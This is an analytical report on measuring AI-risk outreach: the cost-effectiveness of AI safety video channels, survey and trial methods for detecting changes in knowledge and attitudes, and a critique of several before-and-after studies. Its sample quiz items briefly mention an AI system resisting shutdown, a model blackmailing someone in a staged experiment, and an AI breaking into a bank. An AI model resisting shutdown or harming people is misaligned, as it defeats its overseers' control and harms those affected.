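The highest result is about 120 times the lowest positive one, although the video, its audience and its cost are the same in every row. The weights are not absurd, since Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4. Someone who thinks the video frightens people for no good reason gets a negative result, which is correct by that person's values.

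An undecided donor therefore cannot use the measure to determine whether a video is worth funding. It can still help donors who already know what they want, because using it requires them to write down their assumptions. Readers are invited to enter their own weights in the spreadsheet.

Raw minutes allow a firmer comparison. Abramovitch estimates that promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about $0.03 per 15-second view, which gives roughly 8 minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advert gives about the same. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. The AI 2027 video got 525 minutes per dollar, about 65 times as many as paid promotion, and the MechaHitler video got about 18 times as many. No reasonable change in the value of staff time would remove these margins.

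In their headline comparison, Abramovitch and Chen say that good channels produce 150 to 300 minutes per dollar and paid promotion produces 8, but they apply their quality weights only to the figure for good channels.

### Trazzi's 18, 389 or 160

Creators disputed the inputs as soon as the analysis appeared. It gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a figure of 18 minutes per dollar, but he objected that it had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of about ten. He also disputed the $24,000 cost it used, because he had worked for only four weeks on a grant worth $2,000 a week. Using his own numbers, he calculated 389 minutes per dollar.

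Abramovitch stood by the cost and even thought it should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, most of them unpaid. This was a good reason, since leaving out unpaid work would let any creator look efficient by not drawing a salary for a while. Trazzi later accepted the $26,000. He counted 4.15 million minutes of viewing over the whole period, or about 160 minutes per dollar. Trazzi was therefore right about the viewing time, and the first published figure was far too low, but 389 minutes per dollar was too high.

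The result also depends on the quality weights. The authors gave Trazzi's clips an overall weight of 0.1, whereas he put it at about 1, so his 160 minutes become either 16 or about 160. He first rated the clips' fidelity at 0.9. Neel Nanda, another commenter, doubted that anything on TikTok could deserve that score, since most people there are idly scrolling. Trazzi halved it, mainly to match the scale the authors had used for other channels. Nobody in this exchange had a test of what viewers understood, which a fidelity score should be based on.

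Miles found errors in his own entry too. The authors had assumed costs of $1 million over ten years and 31.6 million minutes of viewing. Miles put his total funding at about $300,000. He counted 46 million minutes on his own channel and estimated another 97 million for his Computerphile videos, which the authors had left out. He calculated that they had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, and another commenter pointed out that some of the grants had paid for other projects. If the Computerphile minutes count, Computerphile's spending on those videos should count too. Miles's true cost-effectiveness is unknown but probably well above the published figure.

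The authors listed the Future of Life Institute's podcast with a cost of $500,000 and some 17 million views. Trazzi pointed out that the views were for the Institute's whole channel, and that about 12 million of them came from three films on *Slaughterbots* and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about 1 million. Abramovitch agreed that this entry was very uncertain.

The original ranking of channels is unreliable because several entries were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Most of these errors came to light because Abramovitch and Chen had published early and publicly asked for corrections. But the measure was soon used for fundraising. Mox, a San Francisco venue where Chen had said he might run a fellowship for creators, advertised such a fellowship by claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes.

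### Long videos, bought views and the next dollar

The formula counts one person watching for an hour the same as sixty people watching for a minute each. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on the analysis, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The hour-long video scores higher under the formula, with 240 million minutes watched to the shorter one's 200 million. Abramovitch was unsure which he would choose in that case, but he would choose the long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it, since he doubts that anyone has ever acted because of a one-minute clip.

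This choice can reverse a ranking. When Michael Dickens recalculated the authors' data as views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, ahead of AI in Context with 36 and Miles with 7. Spartz defended long videos by pointing out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip. Advertisers have no stake in AI risk, so their prices are a fair sign that short clips have less influence on what people buy. The prices are weaker evidence about what people learn, because the first minute of a video on an unfamiliar subject may teach more than the fortieth.

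Some channels also pay for part of their audience. Trazzi suspected this of several podcasts because they had very few "likes" for their number of views. He argued that if a podcast buys nearly all its views, its minutes per dollar just measure the price of advertising. Abramovitch answered that the cost already includes spending on adverts, and Chen added that distributing a video is as legitimate an expense as making one. This works if the creator reports the spending, but it does not answer Nanda's objection that people who see an advert did not choose the video and may have little interest in it. The formula can account for this only through a lower audience score, which is again a matter of judgement.

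The measure gives an average of past spending, but donors deciding what to fund next need to know what the next dollar would buy, as Abramovitch himself says. For example, the second 80,000 Hours video cost more than the first and got less than a third of the watch time. Messinger had warned in September 2025, before its release, that a channel's next video should be expected to do worse after a hit like the first. Together, the two videos still produced about 327 raw minutes per dollar. However, a list of established channels leaves out the ones that failed, so a donor backing an unknown presenter should expect much less than the listed averages.

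### Exposure and learning

One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Martin Percy, who has an interest in the point because he makes participatory film workshops, argued that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood anything or changed their minds. He said an accurate title for the analysis would have referred to cost per view. He is right about the figures Abramovitch and Chen used, none of which comes from testing viewers, though researchers could test YouTube viewers separately.

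Likes and comments are also weak evidence of a video's effect. The AI 2027 video drew about 35,000 comments, or one for every 250 views, and people who comment are unlikely to resemble those who watched in silence or left early. Viewers' actions are more informative. Trazzi reports that a video by the small channel Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their representatives, led to some 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. People at ControlAI, which provided the emailing tool, told him this was many more than came from its video with the much larger channel Rational Animations. A donor who chose by views would have picked the video that produced fewer emails, though sending a ready-made email doesn't require much understanding of AI.

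Messinger writes that 80,000 Hours doesn't "have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". She guesses that an hour of video is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the charity's website, because viewers are less likely to be the people the charity wants to reach and probably pay less attention. On that guess, the equivalent of one reading hour costs between $0.34 and about $34 for the AI 2027 video, and between $1.25 and about $125 for the MechaHitler video.

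She concludes that even the lowest value compares well with other programmes the charity thinks worthwhile. That is not obvious for the second video. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' review divided the charity's total costs for 2024 by the hours people spent with its content and got $18 an hour. The comparison is rough because those costs include individual career advice and a job board, but $125 is about seven times as much.

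In December 2025 Messinger told a commenter that her team had not yet settled on a final measure of success and hoped to do so within a quarter or two. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), published in March, gives the MechaHitler video's views and the number of new staff, but does not report what viewers learned or did. The charity did look beyond usage for its job board, where it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements.

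## How can a change in knowledge or attitude be measured?

A questionnaire alone cannot show what a film or workshop did, because a rise in knowledge or worry may also come from the news, the questions themselves, respondents' politeness or the kind of people who attended. Better designs rule out these explanations one by one, and some cost very little.

### Asking people whether they have changed

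The easiest method is to ask people on their way out whether the film has made them more concerned. To answer, they have to remember their earlier view and compare it with their current one, which many cannot do. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this on American adults who gave their opinions on foreign aid, imported medicines and genetically modified food twice in the same survey. Many of them read a short message in between, and afterwards they said whether their view had changed. About 30% of the second answers differed from the first. Respondents described the change correctly in only 39% of these cases, reported no change in half, and reported a change in the wrong direction in 11%.

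People also claim changes that their answers do not show. By Jordan and colleagues' counts, only 41% of claimed changes matched a move in the stated direction, and in 47% the person gave the same answer both times. Some people who repeated their answer may have shifted by less than one step on the scale.

Asking "Are you more concerned?" also shows the audience which answer the host would like. A fairer question lets people give a positive or a negative answer. *Understanding AI* (Gurn, Kirtman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a project at YR Media, an American organisation that trains young journalists. The evaluators told participants that AI was at work in a list of familiar apps and asked whether this changed their opinion. In 2019, 33% said they were now more worried about how AI would change the world. The same share said it was exciting to think about how AI would shape it, which a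 form that mentioned only worry would have missed.

The same evaluators surveyed participants in three successive years. The share who got information about AI from the news rose from 5% in 2019 to 60% in 2021, but most respondents each year were new to the programme, so Gurn and colleagues warn against treating such changes as its effects. A single measurement provides even less evidence of change. Avery (2026), in *Informal STEM Learning as a Pathway to Youth's AI Literacy*, gave 104 young people at three summer camps a questionnaire to establish their starting level and later interviewed a few of them. Avery argues that such camps are an effective way to teach AI literacy. The interviews may support that, but the questionnaire cannot show a change because it was given only once.

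### Before and after

In a before-and-after study, the evaluator asks the same questions twice and subtracts each person's first answer from their second, so the result does not rely on people remembering their earlier opinions. Participants can write the same private code on both forms so the evaluator can match their answers without knowing their names.

If a study doesn't match each person's answers from before and after, people leaving early can make it look as if attitudes changed. Suppose 100 people start with an average risk estimate of 20%, and nobody changes their mind. Twenty sceptics, whose average is 4%, leave before the second survey. The remaining 80 people average 24%, so comparing the two group averages shows a rise of 4 percentage points, while comparing each remaining person's two answers shows no change.

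Matching does not rule out outside news or demand effects. The first questionnaire may also have made people think about a subject they had never considered, so they might have raised their estimates even without seeing a film.

Chance can also mislead organisers who report how many people "became more aware". Suppose a film persuades nobody, but 60% of an audience of 50 give a slightly different estimate of the risk the second time, because they have no firm figure in mind and waver between 15% and 20%. Since they are as likely to go up as down, about 15 people will give a higher estimate and 15 a lower one. An organiser who counts only the rises could report that the film made 30% of the audience more aware of the risk. The average change would be zero, and counting the falls would also show that the film had no overall effect.

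Reporting the share of people who score above a cut-off can exaggerate a real change. *Orientation Sessions Regarding Application of Artificial Intelligence in Obstetric Nursing* followed nursing students at two Egyptian universities. At Beni Suef University, the share with a positive attitude to AI nearly doubled, from 24% to 45.5%. The average attitude score rose only from 27.4 to 29.2, which is less than the typical distance between a student's score and the average. Many students had probably scored just below the cut-off for a positive attitude before the sessions.

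### Seven points minus three

A comparison group shows what would have happened without the film. In a hypothetical study, one group watches a film about AI risk and another watches one about coral reefs. Both groups estimate the risk from AI before and after watching. The average estimate rises by 7 points in the AI group and by 3 points in the coral reef group.

The reef film can hardly have raised anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, so the 3 points must have another cause, such as the news or the first questionnaire. That cause presumably affected the viewers of the AI film as well, so the evaluator attributes 7 − 3 = 4 points to the AI film. Without the second group, the evaluator would have credited it with all 7. Researchers adopted comparison groups about a century ago because they had noticed that testing people could itself change them, according to *Can Research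 Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011).

The subtraction works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. People who choose a film about AI risk probably follow AI news more closely than people who choose one about coral reefs, so an event like the OpenAI incident could have affected them more. The nursing study has a similar weakness. Positive attitudes rose from 22.8% to 82.4% at Ain Shams University, far more than at Beni Suef. But students were not randomly assigned to the two universities, so different teachers or courses may explain part of the gap.

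A randomised trial deals with self-selection by recruiting people willing to watch either film and then assigning them to one at random. Any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance, which statistics can allow for. The result still applies only to the sort of people who agree to take part, so a trial on volunteers at a university provides little evidence about viewers who come across the film on television.

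The meaning of the 4 points depends on what the comparison group does. If that group watches a film about coral reefs, the trial measures the effect of seeing the AI film rather than nothing about AI. If it reads an article with the same argument, the trial measures the effect of using film instead of text. To test whether discussion helps, an evaluator should show both groups the AI film and let only one discuss it.

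### What the lottery leaves in place

Random assignment does not remove demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researcher wants. People who have just watched a warning about AI can guess those answers more easily than the coral reef audience can. Some of the 4 points may therefore come from demand effects rather than a change in attitude.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments online with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not alter the results, and even paying people to give the expected answer did so only sometimes. But Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratory experiments come mainly from subtle cues when researchers and participants meet. A workshop whose host has spent two hours explaining a danger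 is more like a laboratory experiment than an online survey, so their result does little to rule out demand effects there.

An evaluator can test whether participants are giving the answers they think are wanted. In *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises? (2023)*, the researchers told some participants the purpose of the study before the last survey and compared their answers with those of the others. Simpler precautions also help, such as having someone other than the host collect the forms and mixing the questions about AI with questions on other subjects.

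A comparison group removes the direct effect of the first questionnaire, but the questionnaire may also change how well the film works, because people who have just estimated the risk of extinction may watch more attentively. The Solomon four-group design tests for this by giving the first questionnaire to only half of each group. McCambridge and colleagues describe a study of Norwegian students, some of whom trained to teach their peers about sex. The table shows the share of sexually experienced students who had used a condom the last time they had sex, as measured six months later.

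| | Answered the first questionnaire | Did not answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 70% | 43% |
| Not trained | 51% | 52% |

The training seems to have added 19 points among students who had answered the first questionnaire and subtracted 9 among the others. However, the smallest of the four groups had only 49 students, and the pattern was no longer clear after a year. A study of cancer screening among Cherokee women found the opposite pattern, with a gain of 6 points among women interviewed beforehand and 13 among the rest. McCambridge and colleagues found only ten suitable studies and could not determine whether questioning people beforehand changes the effect of an intervention.

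Newer studies mostly suggest that the problem is small. *Disaster Medicine Training for Medical Students in Lebanon* found no detectable difference in later test scores between students who had and had not taken a test before the course. *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*, a trial with 632 people, found that the first questionnaire affected just one outcome, a question about how likely people thought they were to get a disease. The trial measured many outcomes, so this result could easily be chance, but evaluators who ask for risk estimates should be aware of it. Jordan and colleagues, who ran six experiments on each of three samples, found that asking beforehand made effects look about 20% smaller on average. If this also holds for films, a true effect of 5 points would be measured as 4.

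Even if a lottery decides who sees the AI film, the remaining viewers will no longer match the comparison group if the film annoys sceptics and they stop answering. Subtracting each person's first answer from their second does not solve this when the people who leave are the ones whose estimates would have fallen. An evaluator should report how many people left each group, compare the first answers of those who left with those who stayed, and ask everyone assigned to a film for a second answer, including people who stopped watching. The evaluator can also make a cautious estimate by assuming that the film had no effect on the missing viewers. If a quarter of the viewers are missing, an effect of 4 points among the rest is then an effect of 3 points overall.

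A randomised trial with follow-up adds another measurement weeks or months later. This rules out the possibility that the film produced only a passing mood, and it probably weakens people's wish to please a host they met a month ago. But more participants drop out as the wait gets longer. In the four studies of adults that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, researchers reached between 68% and 89% of participants after six to twelve months. A free film screening with one reminder email would probably lose more.

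### How many people?

A trial needs enough people for the effect of the film to stand out from the ordinary differences between them. The usual formula for comparing the averages of two groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. The difference is the smallest effect the evaluator wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that one in twenty trials of an ineffective film would wrongly find an effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that four in five trials would detect an effect of the chosen size if it existed.

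People's risk estimates vary a lot, so a standard deviation of 25 points is a reasonable assumption. The evaluator then needs 2 × 2.8² × 25² ÷ 5² = 392 people per group to detect a difference of 5 points.

Adjusting for people's first answers can reduce this number because those answers predict much of the variation in the second. If the two answers have a correlation of *r* (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 gives a multiplier of 0.51, which reduces 392 to 200. Subtracting the first answer from the second reduces it less, to about 235. Gelman (2016), in *Balancing bias and variance in the design of behavioral studies*, gives the standard advice to measure everyone beforehand and adjust for the result, although he prefers to go further and compare each person with themselves under different conditions.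 That is hard to do with a film because a person who has seen it can't go back to not having seen it.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) also recommends measuring people twice. For an effect of the same relative size, Jordan and colleagues cite its figures of about 1,000 people in total without a first measurement and 200 to 600 with one. The formula gives totals of 784 and 400.

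The 20% shrinkage offsets part of the reduction in sample size. If a true effect of 5 points appears as 4, the trial needs about 312 people per group, which is still fewer than the 392 needed without the adjustment. But when the correlation between the two answers is below 0.6, the shrinkage increases the required sample by more than the adjustment reduces it. Correlations are likely to be lower over weeks than within one survey, so a long gap between questionnaires makes the first one less useful.

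Evaluators should then allow for dropout by dividing the required sample size by the share of people they expect to keep. With 20% dropout, a sample of 200 becomes 200 ÷ 0.8 = 250. A second questionnaire can also make people drop out. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the promised gains in precision assume that the design does not cause any participants to leave.

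| Difference to detect | Second answer only | Adjusted for first answer (*r* = 0.7) | Adjusted, with 20% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,089 | 556 | 695 |
| 5 points | 392 | 200 | 250 |
| 10 points | 98 | 50 | 63 |
| 15 points | 44 | 23 | 28 |

These sample sizes are per group and apply only if each person answers independently, but people who discuss a film together influence one another. If each workshop has *m* participants whose answers have a correlation of ρ with one another, the evaluator should multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ. For workshops of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, this is 1.95, so a trial of workshops needs nearly twice as many people as a trial in which everyone watches alone.

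### Writing questions that have right answers

A good knowledge question has an answer that optimists and pessimists about AI would both accept. That rules out asking how large the risk is, but an evaluator can still ask what a disputed argument says. For example, a question could ask why some researchers think an AI system might resist being switched off. The correct answer would be that it could not complete its task once it was off. The wrong options could be that it would be afraid to die, that its makers had programmed it to survive, or that it would hate its users. A viewer who finds the argument absurd can still choose the correct answer.

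Questions about new cases test whether people can apply what they were taught. After a film that explains misuse and loss of control, viewers could read a short description of an AI system breaking into a bank and say whether it is a case of misuse or loss of control. If the film had used the same example, the question would test only memory.

A test should also measure whether people come away with exaggerated beliefs about AI risk. It could include questions on whether most experts expect AI to cause human extinction, and whether a model that blackmailed someone did so in ordinary use or in a staged experiment. A film that teaches the loss-of-control argument well but leaves viewers wrong on both points has had a mixed result, which would not show up in a test limited to what the film teaches well. Games that train players to spot fakes need a similar check, since players may become suspicious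 of everything.

Guessing inflates scores. If 40% of people know the answer and the rest guess among four options, 55% will get it right. A "don't know" option reduces guessing. The wrong options must also be plausible. Gurn and colleagues asked young people to pick the best definition of AI from six. Between 53% and 60% chose the one about computers doing tasks that people would normally do, but in 2020 as many as 24% chose a wrong answer that described virtual reality.

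People may learn from the test itself, so an evaluator can write two versions of similar difficulty, give each to half the audience before the film, and swap them afterwards. The evaluator can also include one or two questions on topics the film does not mention. If scores on those questions rise as much as scores on the others, the film is probably not the reason.

Self-rated understanding cannot replace these measures, as Kirkpatrick's finding suggests. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) cites research in which people could not recognise deepfakes (convincing fake videos or recordings) but were highly confident that they could. A lively film can likewise raise confidence without improving understanding. It may even lower the self-ratings of people who learned the most, if they find out how much they had misunderstood.

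### Ready-made scales and tests

Evaluators can use questionnaires that researchers have already validated, for example by checking whether the items belong together and whether the scores relate to other measures as expected. But Lintner found that 13 of the 16 available AI-literacy scales rely on self-ratings. One of the most widely used, the AI Literacy Scale, includes the statement "I can recognize the AI technology used in my educational applications and software". *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* gives this example and reports excellent reliability for the scale. That means only that people answer its 12 items consistently, which they could do while overrating themselves on all of them.

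Self-ratings can be reasonable if the evaluator labels them correctly. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* used 20 self-rated items before and after a workshop and called the outcome "self-perceived AI literacy", so readers know that a higher score may reflect more confidence, more skill or both.

Only three of the 16 scales in the review test what people know. The AI literacy test has 31 questions for university students, the AI-CI has 20 multiple-choice questions for middle school pupils, and SAIL4ALL has 56 items for the general population. SAIL4ALL is the obvious candidate for a public audience, and its true-or-false version takes about nine minutes, but Lintner found only mixed support for its structure. The AI-CI has the best evidence that its scores detect change, which is the property an evaluator needs most. Nobody had tested any of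 the 16 scales for comparability across cultures. Some questions about current uses of AI will also go out of date.

None of the three tests has AI risk as its main subject. SAIL4ALL is typical, and covers what AI is, what it can do, how it works and how people should use it. A viewer could learn from a film why a system might resist correction, and why critics doubt that it would, without scoring higher on these tests. They are better for describing an audience before a film, or for checking whether general knowledge of AI affects how people respond to the film.

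Attitude scales are often shorter. *Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI* used ATAI, which has five statements. People rate how much they fear AI, trust it, and expect it to benefit humankind, destroy humankind or cause many job losses. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale is longer and gives separate scores for positive and negative views.

Such scales allow comparisons with other studies, but they are too coarse for most questions about AI risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and thinks this alarmingly high has no good way to answer the statement that AI will destroy humankind. Total scores also mix fear of unemployment with fear of extinction, though a film could raise one and lower the other. An evaluator can also ask people to estimate the risk, and ask separately about misuse, jobs and loss of control. The risk estimate needs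 a time limit, such as "by 2100". Some people write 50% when they mean they have no idea.

### Watching what people do

People often misreport their own actions. In *How social media creators shape mass politics (2025)*, a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, the researchers checked official records and found that 28% of participants had said they voted when they had not. A simple count of people's stated good intentions is therefore unreliable. But the estimated effects on political opinions were nearly the same for these participants as for those who had told the truth, so misreporting does not always distort a comparison between groups.

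An evaluator can instead give participants a chance to act. After the last question, participants in both groups might see a link to a real petition, and the evaluator would count the signatures from each group. Offering two petitions, one for stricter rules on AI and one against them, would make it harder to guess what the evaluator wants. Or each participant could receive a dollar to keep or to give to one of several charities, only one of which works on AI risk. The other charities are needed because a moving film may make people more generous in general.

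People asked to sign a petition in front of the host may still sign because they think the host expects it (a demand effect), so they should decide in private. Measuring changes in rare actions also requires large trials. Detecting a rise in signatures from 5% to 8% would require about 1,055 people per group.

### What a small workshop can afford

A workshop organiser with no research budget can still run a small randomised trial by holding two sessions. Suppose 60 people sign up. The organiser tells them there are two dates and draws lots to decide who attends which. Those who wait for the second session are the comparison group.

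| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| On signing up | Questionnaire | Questionnaire |
| Week 1 | Workshop | |
| Day after the workshop | Questionnaire | Questionnaire |
| Week 5 | Questionnaire | Questionnaire |
| Week 6 | | Workshop |

The second group has to wait until after the week 5 follow-up to attend the workshop, because otherwise there would be no comparison group. Everyone eventually attends, which makes the lottery easier to justify.

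The questionnaire should take about five minutes. It can open with a question about the most important problems facing the country, before anything reveals that the subject is AI. Eight knowledge questions follow, including two on topics the workshop doesn't cover. Participants then give a risk estimate and answer Pew's question about whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, for which national figures exist. They use a private code and fill in the form online, where neither the host nor their neighbours can see their answers. The survey needs only a free online tool and a small prize draw for people who complete all three rounds.

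Before the first session, the organiser should write down which result matters most. For a workshop of this size, that should be the knowledge score. If 24 people remain in each group, the trial has a good chance of detecting a gain of one and a half correct answers out of eight, assuming a standard deviation of two. For the risk estimate, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points. If the first group's estimate rose by 4 points more than the second's, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 14. To detect a difference of 5 points, the organiser would have to combine the results of at least eight or nine such rounds.

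The write-up should give the number of people who signed up, attended and answered each time, the averages for both groups, and the results of every question, including the disappointing ones. If only one session is possible, the organiser can ask the same questions before and after it and check whether scores rose more on what the workshop taught than on the two questions it did not cover. This is much weaker than a lottery, but it can reveal a rise unrelated to the teaching.

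## Do factual films and videos about AI risk change what viewers believe?

People usually give a higher estimate of AI risk just after watching or reading a warning about it. It is unclear how much of that rise the warning causes, because nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a factual film or video about AI risk. The direct evidence consists of a few before-and-after surveys, a pilot study that asked people only afterwards whether they had changed their minds, and some research with written texts.

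### Seventeen articles and videos

Most of the direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants the public to know more about existential risks. In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis ran ten online surveys for it, each with 50 adults in the United States or the Netherlands. Everyone in a survey saw the same news article or video and answered the same questions before and after it.

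Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that the average estimate across all 500 participants rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction. An average of 40% moved AI up their list or added it, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

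A reader objected that Georgiadis had counted the rises and ignored the falls. The Observatory replied that it had also calculated average changes, and the 6.8-point figure is one of them. The objection matters little for the ranking question, because only about 7% of participants named AI beforehand, so hardly anyone could have moved it down. A different weakness of that question is that any subject comes to mind more readily just after people have read about it.

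With 500 people, chance could alter the 6.8-point figure by only a point or two. But the study had no comparison group, so the figure also includes any effect of viewers giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and any effect of having answered the first questionnaire. The study also had no follow-up.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One commenter warned that its American users are unusually well educated and liberal, and that 74% of them had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Participants with a bachelor's degree raised their estimates about 3 points more than people with other levels of education, so a sample with too many graduates would slightly overstate the effect on the general public. Women raised their estimates about 4 points more than men.

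In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 per item. It added a question asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Item | Average rise in risk estimate | Average rise in concern | Moved AI up the list or added it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 | 48% |
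| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 | 48% |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 | 48% |
| The Economist | 8 points | 1.5 | 52% |
| Fox News, video | 8 points | 0.7 | 30% |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 points | 1.3 | not stated |
| Fox News, article | 4 points | 0.9 | 30% |

Across the seven items, risk estimates rose by an average of about 7.6 points and concern by about 1.2. The rise in risk estimates is close to the earlier study's result, so chance is a less likely explanation. But because both studies used the same design, the similarity doesn't help rule out other explanations.

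An average can rise by 7 or 8 points without the typical participant moving that far. If 5 people in a group of 50 jump from 10% to 80% and the other 45 don't change their answers, the average rises by 7 points. Something like this may have happened with the CNN item and the two from Fox, where the median (the middle answer) rose much less than the average. The Observatory suggests that a few very high answers may explain the difference.

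It also concludes that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. The risk estimates do not support this conclusion, because Fox's video did as well as The Economist, and one of Time's articles tied for last. The estimates could hardly support any ranking of the items, because if answers vary as much as the sample-size calculations above assumed, chance alone can separate two groups of 50 by up to about 8 points, more than the gap between the best and worst items.

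The other two measures fit the conclusion better. The two Fox items raised concern the least, and each led about 30% of people to move AI up their lists, compared with about 50% for four items from trusted outlets. Trust is a plausible explanation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a master's study of 1,200 Americans, also found that a message's credibility matters for raising people's sense of risk. But the Fox pieces may simply have been weaker. The Observatory could have separated the two explanations by showing everyone the same article and varying only the outlet's logo.

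### A comparison over time that follows nobody

The second study's analysis of awareness "over time" compares the answers that two separate samples gave before they saw anything. The share who named AI among three possible causes of extinction was 6.9% among the participants of December 2022 and 12.3% among those of April 2023. The Observatory reports no second contact with anyone from the first sample, and it lists long-term effects as a subject for future research.

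The comparison therefore doesn't show whether an article or video had a lasting effect. The rise may be an effect of the news, since ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022 and at least 80% of the participants in every April survey had heard of it. But only the first sample included Dutch people, so part of the rise could be a difference between countries. The Observatory also describes the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%, but the growth is 78%, since 12.3% is 178% of 6.9%.

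### Three minutes of reading

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts about AI risk. The first reported experts' worries. The second explained why a machine might pursue a goal too literally and seek resources along the way. The third compared people to a child hiring someone to run a company, as *Writing Doom* does. The fourth was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

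Participants spent an average of three minutes reading the text and answering the questions. 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson thinks this confirms that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence.

Wilson's 79% is much weaker evidence than the Observatory's 6.8 points. Wilson never asked people how concerned they were before they read the text, so the result depends on their own account of how they had changed. In the experiment by Jordan and colleagues described above, only 41% of such claims matched a change in people's answers. If the same were true here, about 32% of participants, rather than 79%, would have moved in the direction they reported. This is a rough guess because the subjects were different.

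The form also favoured reports of more concern. It offered one option for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for "more concerned", so someone who ticked a box at random would report more concern three times out of five. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. In the acknowledgements, Wilson thanks friends and family for putting up with months of talk about AI risk, so those who took part must have known which answer would please Wilson.

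The story produced the largest reported changes and the text on literal goals the smallest, at least for concern. As Wilson says, the differences among the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. But Wilson misreads the Cohen's *f* of 0.228 for concern as a moderate effect of the reading. In this analysis, Cohen's *f* measures how much the four groups differed from one another, so it would have been zero if all four texts had raised everyone's concern equally.

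### An evening at Harvard

The most recent study measured a live event. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that chatbots understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

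Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that about 180 people attended the event, of whom 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. They could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range to calculate averages.

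The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one. The table shows the change by how much people said they had known about the subject before that day, leaving out one person who had known nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
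| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern could arise because the event gave newcomers arguments that the others had already considered, or because newcomers were unsure of their first estimates and readier to adopt the speaker's. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard a lot of new material might well have decided that they had known little before. The fall among experts is based on only two people.

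The study's summary leads with the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because the median answer moved only from one range to the next, and the midpoints of those ranges are 20 points apart. The average rise of about 6 points describes the change better. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey did not change their views, the average rise among everyone who took that survey was about 4 points.

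This audience was also unusually worried about AI. Before Soares spoke, their average answer was 50.5%, whereas AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% after it, but such high initial agreement left little room to show an effect.

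Soares and Kestin evaluated an event at which both had been on stage, with Soares as the speaker. They acknowledge that people who have just listened to a warning may feel pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymous answers only partly remove that pressure. They also argue that people really changed their beliefs, because those whose estimates rose tended to become more confident as well. That doesn't settle the question, because a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not the arguments are sound, and someone who wants to please the speaker can give higher answers to both questions.

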